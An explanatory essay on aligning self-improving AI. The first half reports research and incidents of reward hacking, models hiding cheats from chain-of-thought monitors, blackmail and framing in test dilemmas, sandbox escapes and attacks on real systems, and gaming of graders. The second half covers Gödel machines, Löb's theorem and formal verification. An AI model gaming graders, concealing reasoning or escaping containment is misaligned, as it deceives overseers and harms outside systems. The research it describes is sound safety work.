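Rewards can come from people who compare answers, from another AI that judges answers against written principles, or from automatic checks such as software tests. This method is the most flexible, because a judge can recognise good work that nobody could have demonstrated. But the judge is only a proxy for the intended aim, and the method has all of the judge's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.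 The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. Two months later it froze its training environments (the tasks models practise on, with their tools and scoring rules) and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults, including broken tasks and openings for reward hacking.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate transcripts of good conduct. Developers can also continue pretraining on documents written to encourage it, such as articles about how the model behaves or stories about admirable AIs. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than from later reinforcement learning. They had expected otherwise, and did not extend the claim to other companies' models.

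Only inspecting the model's internals could, even in principle, distinguish two aims that produce identical behaviour. Researchers record activations, the numbers a network computes as it works, and look for patterns that correspond to particular concepts, but nobody can yet read a large model's aim this way. Højmark and colleagues mention an Anthropic monitor of this kind, which detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of a sample of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. However, a model can be aware of a grader without aiming for what it rewards.

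### From cheating on code to wider misconduct

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests. The researchers described some ways to cheat to a model, either in its instructions or in training documents, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats worked. Training on the documents alone did not increase misconduct, which suggests that the rewarded cheating caused it.

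In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. One cheat ended the program with a success code before any test could run, and another rewrote the test report to read "passed". In one version, the instructions described the cheats and told the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat under most of the training settings.

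The wider misconduct did appear, but unevenly. One run of a small model, Olmo 7B, ended with an average misconduct rate of 12.8 per cent. It framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials of one test, but its rates on three other tests were between 2.5 and 5.5 per cent. A control model, trained the same way but without working cheats, also drifted slightly towards misconduct, so cheating may not explain all of the increase. The larger Olmo 32B averaged only about 6 per cent, but this was clearly higher than its control. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone made two of the four models worse. The effect seems real, but nobody can yet predict how strong it will be.

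Anthropic's next experiment used a much larger, Opus-class model. According to Anthropic's August 2026 account, the company deliberately trained this model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it, and attacked other organisations' systems. It tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model did nothing comparable.

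When there was no sign of a grader, however, the Opus-class model behaved about as well as an ordinary Claude model. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts this with earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code also recommended taking expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. A model that misbehaves everywhere is easy to catch, but the Opus-class model would refuse to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, and might agree once the prompt added that someone would grade the answer.

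### Examples of good conduct, and the reasons for it

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where misconduct would serve the model's goal. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different datasets, whose sizes they measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

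| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about zero |

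Ten thousand examples of the right action in nearly the same situation did little to reduce misconduct, while a much smaller set of conversations giving advice on other people's problems almost eliminated it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misconduct on the test was 19 per cent when the researchers left out the last step of preparing the advice, in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution.

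They also ran separate audits, in which an automated system probed for many kinds of misconduct. Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but not the audit results. Developers who train this way lose the test as a way to detect misconduct, even though most of the misconduct remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. The model trained on advice did best overall in the audits.

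Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct arose because safety training had consisted mostly of chat and had not covered cases where the model acts on its own. In those cases, they suggest, the model continued the scene as a story, and AIs in stories often turn against their makers. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

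So training can generalise well beyond its examples, which is a substantial result, but it is harder to say whether the model acquired the intended aim. The trained model answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself, which suggests that it had learned a good deal about Claude's character without fully adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and later models still caused serious incidents.

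### Penalising the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what is called a chain of thought. This is often the easiest place to see a bad plan. If training penalises bad plans found there, a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the plan or by leaving it out of the text. If cheating still earns a reward, a model that hides its plan and carries it out earns more reward than one that gives it up.

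Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, includes a measurement of this effect. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of cheats that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of cheats also grew by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

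Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. Anthropic tries to avoid it too, but found in 2026 that faulty configurations had exposed its models' reasoning to training in a fraction of its runs. Other kinds of pressure may do similar damage. When Golechha and colleagues added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, their models learned to cheat while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly.

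### When a model recognises a test

Developers mostly judge a model's aim by putting it in tempting situations and watching what it does. This works badly if the model can tell a test from real use. Suppose a model with the wrong aim misbehaves in a fifth of the tempting situations it thinks are real and never in those it recognises as tests, while a model with the right aim never misbehaves. Before testing a model, a developer thinks the two aims are equally likely. The model then passes 50 separate tests.

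| Share of tests the bad model recognises | Chance that it passes all 50 | Remaining probability that the aim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 70,000 | about 0.001% |
| 90% | 36% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 47% |

If the model recognises every test, passing any number of them gives the developer no evidence that it has the intended aim. If it recognises only some, running thousands of tests would help only if each had an independent chance of fooling it, but tests written by the same team tend to share the same giveaways.

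Højmark and colleagues devised a way to measure how much a model's conduct depends on what it expects a grader to reward. They make two copies of the model and train each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward a feature *f* and that the developer wants its opposite. The other learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often *f* appears in their work:

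> grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, developer does not) − rate of f (developer wants f, grader does not)

The feature might be one of two equivalent ways to write a loop in Python. If the first copy uses it 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the developer would have a negative gap. Setting the grader against the developer matters because merely having heard a lot about the feature would make both copies use it more.

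When they applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training, the gap tended to grow as the run went on. Preferences between other authorities changed much less. Training also changed the results of an honesty test, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on which behaviour it had learned that graders reward, much more than it did for the early version. To check the method, the researchers measured an open model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model.

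These results come from models without their final safety training, so they do not show that released products are reward-seekers. But awareness of tests is also growing in released models. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's two reports on the model, finds this awareness much higher than before, with mixed evidence about how far it affects the results. In one case it quotes, the model decides against tampering with a compiler because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but the reason would not apply where no researcher was watching. Recognising a test also does not always improve behaviour. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that often identified alignment tests correctly, reasoned about them at length and then chose the bad action.

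The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a simulated one, can do more damage. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that everything was simulated. Yet when other copies of the model were shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when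 the evidence was unambiguous.

Pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe. Analysis of the model's internals weakly suggested that it was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed. If a model can convince itself that a real situation is a test, its good behaviour in situations it believes are real does not establish how it will behave in situations that are real.

### The optimists' case

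Even so, current models are mostly well behaved, and by many measures they are improving. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a December 2026 benchmark by the security start-up Gray Swan of how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, though models from several other companies reached double figures. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The real incidents were rare. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In the four incidents it did find, the models showed no goal beyond the assigned task and did not try to hide what they had done.

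Training can also reduce known faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten faults that have public tests, including deception and flattery. The best training methods reduced each fault, and the improvement carried over to tests that weren't used to develop the methods and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Yudkowsky and others saw a reason for optimism in the experiment with insecure code. If a little bad training can make a model bad in general, a little good training might make it good in general, because pretraining has already given it a concept of goodness to build on. The results with ethical advice fit this explanation well. The model trained on 80 exploitable environments fits it less well, since it kept behaving well in one kind of situation but not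 in another.

For everyday use, the optimists are largely right. A company can get an assistant that answers questions politely and refuses to help criminals. The first system in a self-improving line needs more than that. It will have a great many opportunities to cheat, so even a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean many dishonest acts. Some of those opportunities will arise when it judges its own successors, where one bad decision could matter more than thousands of good ones. The measured improvement is also mostly in faults that someone has already identified. After progress on the blackmail test, Anthropic researchers explored a broader range of simulated workplaces and found frontier models altering records, hiding changes to code and mislabelling transcripts.

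### Evidence about the aim itself

A convincing demonstration would begin with models whose aims the experimenters know. One team could train some models with the intended aim and others with a concealed wrong one, then give them to auditors who do not know which is which. Højmark and colleagues took a first step by training three models to please the user, the grader or the developer. On short programming tasks, their measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. But those models had a crude bias and did not try to hide it. Auditors would have to succeed with models that are as capable as the system in question, know about the audit, and have been trained to pass it.

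The auditors could then test the real candidate. It should behave the same way whether it expects a grader, no grader, or a grader that rewards something harmful. Before it starts work in an unfamiliar setting, the auditors should write down what they predict it will do there, including when it will refuse, and then compare this with what it does. If they also claim to have found the aim in its activations, altering that part of the network should change its choices in the way they predicted. Agreement among these methods would be strong evidence because each can fail for a different reason. However, Anthropic describes building tests that represent real use as an open research problem, and its auditors did not foresee the 2026 incidents.

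## Accepting only changes that are proved to be good

Even if the first system has the right aim, one bad change to its own code could ruin that aim. The strictest rule for accepting changes would let the system install a change only after it has proved mathematically that the change is good.

The case for such a strict rule starts from the fact that small risks accumulate over many changes. If each change independently has probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving the million changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000. For a 99 per cent chance of survival, *p* can be no more than about 1 in 100 million. Testing can hardly establish a rate that low, because 95 per cent confidence would require observing about 300 million trial changes without a failure and judging every one correctly.

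Proofs that different changes are good can fail together, because they all rely on the same three assumptions: that the axioms (the statements a proof takes as given) are true, that the program checking the proofs works, and that the proved statement means what the builders intended. If all three hold, every accepted change is good, whether there are ten or a million. If one is false, the same fault can let through any number of bad changes. To be 99 per cent sure that a million changes are all good, builders would therefore need to be 99 per cent sure of the three assumptions together, instead of 99.999999 per cent sure of each separate change. Yudkowsky and colleagues based their hope of guaranteeing an agent's motivations on the near-perfect predictability of computer chips, and named the Gödel machine as a theoretical toy system to build on.

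### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs that some rewrite of the machine's software would be an improvement. A rewrite may replace either program. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves, as this machine's proofs refer to its own code.

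The machine's goal is a utility function, *u*, which assigns a number to each combination of the machine's internal state *s* and the state of its environment, *Env*. A typical one is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

> u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T), given s and Env ]

Everything the machine can prove follows from axioms that its builders write into it at the start.

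| Axioms about | Example |
|---|---|
| The hardware | The counter that marks the next instruction goes up by one each cycle, unless the program jumps elsewhere |
| Rewards and costs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a particular input reads "11" |
| The environment | Inputs follow one of a stated set of probability distributions |
| Mathematics | The usual rules of arithmetic and probability |
| The initial state | The contents of memory at the start, including the machine's own program |
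| The goal | The definition of *u* |

The search for an improvement then goes as follows:

1. The searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, which write proofs. They can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording something the machine has just read from its own memory, so no invalid step can get in.
2. A proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*.
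3. A checking instruction looks at the last line of the proof. It is looking for a "target theorem", a statement that at some time *t* the machine will do better by running *switchprog* than by carrying on as it is:

> u(state at t, switching) > u(state at t, not switching)

4. If the theorem is there and *t* has not yet passed, the machine waits for *t* and then hands control to *switchprog*.

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal", provided the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. The proof relies on the fact that a machine that does not switch keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite available now is worth 100 units of reward. If the machine would probably find one worth 130 within the hour, while losing little reward in the meantime, then continuing to search is worth more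 than 100, so the target theorem is false and the machine waits. Schmidhuber argues that the same reasoning covers later generations, because a proof that a rewrite is useful already takes into account all the further rewrites it makes possible.

### What the optimality theorem leaves open

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It compares switching to a rewrite now with continuing to search, using the machine's own measure and assumptions. It does not imply that the machine will ever find a rewrite, and a machine that never finds one keeps its original program.

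The machine also accepts any utility function that someone can write formally, so it does not solve the problem of stating the aim. It may even change its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the best way to earn reward is to stimulate a pleasure centre as fast as possible, for ever. There the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, which would be an optimal self-improvement according to the theorem.

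The axioms about the world may be false even if they are consistent. A safe conclusion needs the stronger property of soundness, which means that everything the axioms prove is true. For example, axioms describing an ordinary oscillator would not have covered the evolved circuit that worked as a radio receiver. Schmidhuber acknowledges that real hardware makes errors and suggests a version of his machine whose theorems hold only with a stated probability. This version would again have to keep its probability of error per change extremely low.

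Finally, proofs may take too long to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof techniques, giving more to shorter ones. If the technique that works gets a fraction *P* of the time, the search takes about 1/*P* times as long as running that technique alone. In a language with 50 instructions, a technique 20 instructions long gets 1/50²⁰ of the time, so the search takes about 10³⁴ times as long. Schmidhuber calls the searcher optimal only in the sense that this factor stays the same as the problems get harder. The machine can rewrite the searcher to reduce the factor, but it must first find a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

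Some proofs would be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that it helps without calculating the exact benefit. But Gödel's work implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to pass over some improvements. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much about an improvement whose benefit has no proof either. This comparison is fair only for programmers who insist on proof, and most programmers make changes without it.

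### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A harder problem arises when a system that relies on proofs has to decide whether to build another one. Suppose a system controls the valves in a chemical plant and opens a valve only when a formal theory, *T*, proves that doing so is safe. Suppose it could install a successor that uses the same rule and theory but finds proofs faster. The argument for installing it seems trivial. The successor will open a valve only if *T* proves that doing so is safe, and whatever *T* proves is true, so the successor will open a valve only when doing so is safe.

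The system cannot use this argument, because *T* cannot prove that whatever *T* proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little of this self-trust a theory can have. Write □*p* for "*T* proves *p*". Löb's theorem then reads:

> If T proves (□p → p), then T proves p.

So *T* can prove "if *T* proves *p*, then *p* is true" only when it can already prove *p*. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates how strange this is with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that was then open. A theory that could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true" could also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis was true.

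The theorem has a short proof. Assume that *T* proves □*p* → *p*.

1. Gödel's technique for self-reference produces a sentence *L* that means "if *L* has a proof, then *p*".
2. Suppose *L* has a proof. Then *T* proves "if *L* has a proof, then *p*". *T* can also confirm that *L* has a proof, so *T* proves *p*. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, and so it proves □*L* → □*p*.
3. Together with the assumption, this gives □*L* → *p*.
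4. But that is exactly what *L* means, so *T* has now proved *L*. *T* can confirm that it has done so, which gives □*L*.
5. From □*L* and □*L* → *p*, *T* proves *p*.

In the chemical plant, the system can therefore prove "if my successor finds a proof that this valve is safe, it is safe" only for valves that it can already prove safe. It would have to do its successor's work in advance, so it would gain nothing from a cleverer successor. If the builders added an axiom that everything *T* proves is true, where *T* includes the new axiom, the system could prove every statement, including that every valve is safe. Limiting the system to short proofs does not help either, because Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

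Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed that it affects Gödel machines too. To prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged, the machine has to reason about what it would do if it carried on. It cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it cannot rule out that they contain a contradiction, from which anything follows. The unchanged machine might then "prove" that some plan is worthwhile, and that plan might by luck lead to the best possible future. Because the machine cannot exclude this possibility, it cannot in general prove that the rewrite is better. It still can when carrying on wastes time whatever happens next, as when an unrewarding set-up phase delays a simple action that earns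 a high reward. Schmidhuber's claim that one proof covers all later generations therefore holds only where such a proof exists, and Löb's theorem makes such proofs much rarer than they seem.

### Weaker successors, narrower claims and fixed checkers

A system can prove that a theory weaker than its own is trustworthy. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of theories that starts from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The next theory, T₁, adds the axiom that whatever ZFC proves is true. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A system that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, but after seven rewrites the successor uses ZFC and can't approve another.

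Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, though it may be less of a handicap than it sounds. The mathematics allows builders who expect a million changes to start on rung 1,000,000. They could also move a system that has run out of rungs back up the ladder, because anyone who believes ZFC has good reason to believe the rungs above it. But that decision would rest on human judgement, and the system could not justify it by its own rules.

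Simply letting a system trust successors as strong as itself leads to what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed at some point, no matter when. It reasons that it can safely wait, because its next version will either press the button or find a proof that the button will be pressed later. Every later version reasons in the same way, so the button is never pressed. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids this because it cannot prove that its later self will act, so it presses the button at once. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle must therefore let a system trust its successors without bringing the paradox back.

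Limiting the claims that one generation accepts from the next is more promising. In 2013 Fallenstein constructed an infinite series of sound theories, each of which can prove that the next one's theorems are true if they state that some checkable condition holds at every moment. An example is "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world", for all *t*. If such a statement is false, it fails at some particular moment, and any reasonable theory can prove this by checking that moment. A theory that also proved the statement would contradict itself. Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is therefore enough to trust its proofs of such statements.

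That form suits safety rules well, since most of them forbid something at every moment. It suits goals less well, because nothing that happens at a single moment can refute a statement like "someone will eventually press the button". Fallenstein and Soares handle many goals by giving later results less weight. Results after some distant date then add so little to the total that the system can put a limit on their contribution and reason about the time before.

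The most practical proposal is to leave some of the system unchanged. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests forbidding the new agent to act, so that it serves only as a theorem-proving assistant. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of the code it may rewrite. At the chemical plant, the successor would look for proofs, and the old checker would check each one before any valve opened. Nobody would need a general proof that the successor is trustworthy, because checking a proof is quick even if finding it was hard. However, the system could never improve its checker, and it would need a separate proof for every action. It could not take any action whose safety nobody can prove, which includes nearly everything that involves people.

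Other researchers have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two replacements that avoid the obstacle. Löb's theorem follows from self-reference and three ordinary assumptions about proof or belief, so any logic that avoids it has to weaken one of these. Everyday reasoning may still work in a weaker logic, but researchers would have to show that a system that checks its own code can still do its job with it.

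### Probabilities in place of certainty

Löb's theorem concerns certainty, so a system that assigns probabilities may avoid it, but knowing those probabilities exactly still leads to contradiction. Consider the sentence "this system gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the system gives it less than one half, and knows this, the sentence is true and should get a probability of 1. If the system gives it one half or more, the sentence is false and should get 0. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues showed that a system can avoid this contradiction by knowing its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly. It then gives the sentence a probability of exactly one half and remains unsure whether the true figure is slightly lower. This allows a system to trust itself almost completely without contradiction. But nobody can compute such probabilities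 in practice, and the approach has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A computer can carry it out, though far too slowly to be useful. For example, a system that has not yet calculated a distant digit of π should give each possible digit a probability of about a tenth, and revise that when it knows more. The method treats these probabilities as market prices. Fast trading programs buy and sell statements, and the prices adjust so that none of these programs can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader could profit from any pattern in the system's errors that a fast program can detect, so the system eventually corrects such errors.

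One consequence is a form of self-trust. If a logical inductor learns that its future self will give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it will give the statement at least about 90 per cent now, without knowing the future self's reasons. This is much closer to what a system needs to rely on a cleverer successor. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and they allow any finite number of mistakes. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that the method's early beliefs can be almost anything. Early mistakes are tolerable in a market for theorems, but when a system builds a line of successors, the first mistake may remove the means to correct later ones.

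Trusting a successor's beliefs is also different from trusting its actions. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another when it would not prefer to modify the other if it had the chance. They study agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would face. They prove that if such an agent chooses its whole plan at once, it never gains by modifying itself, provided that its payoff depends only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. This is easy to prove because later versions of the agent have nothing left to decide.

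Agents that make one decision at a time are more realistic, but they can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose someone asks such an agent to choose a red or a green button, wipes its memory of the choice, and asks again. The agent knows which round it is in. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, it expects $4 from red and only $2 from green, so it chooses red. It will choose green only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green. An agent stuck choosing red would have good reason to rewrite itself.

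Demski and colleagues can prove trust for agents of this kind only by assuming that there are no such traps. They also assume that each self-modification changes just one of the agent's responses, and that the agent knows how good its later choices will be before it knows what they are. They compare this last assumption to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. They call their results preliminary sketches. The theorems also establish only that the agent has no reason to change itself, which does not help a self-improving system recognise which changes are worth making.

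In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares set out the broader goal of an agent that can reason reliably about future versions of itself, even if they are far more intelligent than it is. No proposal so far combines this ability with practical computing requirements and guarantees that hold from the first step.

### Rice's theorem and programs built for proof

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem to argue that verifying an AI is impossible in principle. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not of how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

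No procedure can always tell whether a program will ever open a certain valve. If one could, we could take any program that has nothing to do with valves and add a final line that opens the valve. The new program would open the valve if and only if the original finished, so the procedure could tell whether any program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

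But the theorem applies only to procedures that must give the right answer for *every* program. An acceptance rule can instead reject any program that it cannot prove safe. It will reject some good programs, which is wasteful but not dangerous. Builders can also write programs that are easier to prove safe. Suppose that a huge neural network that nobody understands chooses the temperature of a reactor. Between the network and the heater sits a ten-line program that passes on any setting up to 80 degrees and replaces anything higher with 80. Builders can easily prove that the setting passed to the heater will never exceed 80 degrees, whatever the network does.

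The agents that Fallenstein and Soares study have the same structure. A clever component that nobody fully trusts suggests an action and a proof that the action is at least as good as a default, such as doing nothing. A simple verifier checks the proof and falls back on the default if the proof is invalid. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem depends on an infinite range of cases, whereas a real machine will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Rice's theorem does rule out a safety test that works on every finished system, however it was built. That matters for large neural networks, because they are trained without regard for whether anything can be proved about them.

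### When proofs become cheap

Formal verification means using a computer to check a proof that software meets a precise specification. It already works for substantial programs such as the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, which has a proof that rules out crashes and unsafe operations under stated assumptions. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* suggests building AI systems on verified foundations like this and proving things about each component separately, so that the proofs can be combined into guarantees about the whole system. It also warns that verification might be too expensive for the teams closest to building superintelligence.

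That worry has weakened, because AI systems can now write long proofs in a form that a computer can check. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, since a small, separate program can check every line. This is a rare case in which people can safely use the work of a system whose aim they doubt. Cheap proofs also help with the problem, raised by Pu and colleagues, that earlier checks may no longer hold when the improvement mechanism changes. If a new proof costs a few dollars, a developer can require one after every change.

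An AI that writes proofs still needs a statement to prove. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that each item in its output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to spot and can be fixed with a second line, but nobody can write a complete specification of "does nothing that people would regret".

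*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* says that verification theorems generally show that a system's behaviour will satisfy certain requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. A system with a valid proof can therefore still do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. The 2026 incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems illustrate the problem of false assumptions. A proof that nothing could leave the test environment *if it had no internet connection* would have been valid, but the environment did have a connection. Nobody can prove that the requirements are correct, because that would take a second formal definition of "beneficial" to compare them with.

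Making proofs easier to produce could make a bad requirement more dangerous. A system that searches for changes it can prove meet a requirement is optimising for the requirement as written, which is only a proxy for what people want. When proofs took a lot of work, few changes were proved, and experts thought hard about each one. A system that can examine a billion candidates will find ones that satisfy the wording in ways the people who wrote it never considered. The proof will be correct, and people may trust the result more than they would trust a high test score.

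So the value of cheap proofs depends on which statements people can write down.

| Statement to prove | Can anyone write it formally? | What a proof would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of a routine gives the same outputs as the old one | Yes | The effects of greater speed |
| Data leaves the test environment only through a recorded channel | Yes, given a model of the hardware and network | Routes missing from the model |
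| The system installs no change without a valid proof | Yes | Whether the proved statement was the right one |
| A neural network's output stays within set limits for a given range of inputs | Yes, though it is hard to prove for large networks | Harm done within the limits |
| The successor has the intended aim | No | – |
| The successor's effects are good for people | No | – |

The provable statements are worth having because they would protect the surroundings of a self-improving system: its container, its records, the switch that turns it off and the program that decides whether to accept a change. A fault in any of these could defeat every other precaution, and proofs that take little work could remove whole classes of such faults. Proving the statement in the first row would even allow some self-improvement without a theory of human values, because a faster routine with identical outputs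 doesn't change the system's choices. The one exception is an agent that plans until its time runs out. Faster code lets it examine more plans, and if its aim is imperfect, that can change which plan it chooses.

Most gains in current AI come from changes meant to alter behaviour, above all from training new weights. No one can prove that such a change is good without first defining "good", and learning theory offers only weak substitutes. Its guarantees mostly apply to simple settings, and even there they require impractically large amounts of data. Today's self-improving systems therefore judge changes by their results. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, describes one such system, a coding agent that edits its own code. The paper presents it as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine, with test scores in place of the proof that the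 original machine required.

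## Accepting changes that pass tests

A new search tool can help a coding agent built on one model but confuse an agent built on another, and the only way to find out is to try it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the Gödel machine's proof with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A system can then adopt changes that nobody fully understands, and the evidence for those changes covers only the tasks in the benchmark.

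### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent can edit the program but not the model's weights. The process starts with one simple agent in an archive, and each round tries to add another:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
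2. A model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it joins the archive, and promising agents go on to longer tests.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds over about two weeks on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems from open-source Python projects. With a model from 2024, the best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent. That agent had gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing exact strings, and it made several attempts at a task before a model chose the best one.

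Two comparison runs did worse. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes. In the other, the system had no archive and always built on its latest working version. The archive mattered because the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a version that scored below its parent. A rule requiring every change to raise the score would have ended that line. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the later Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well a whole branch of descendants performs.

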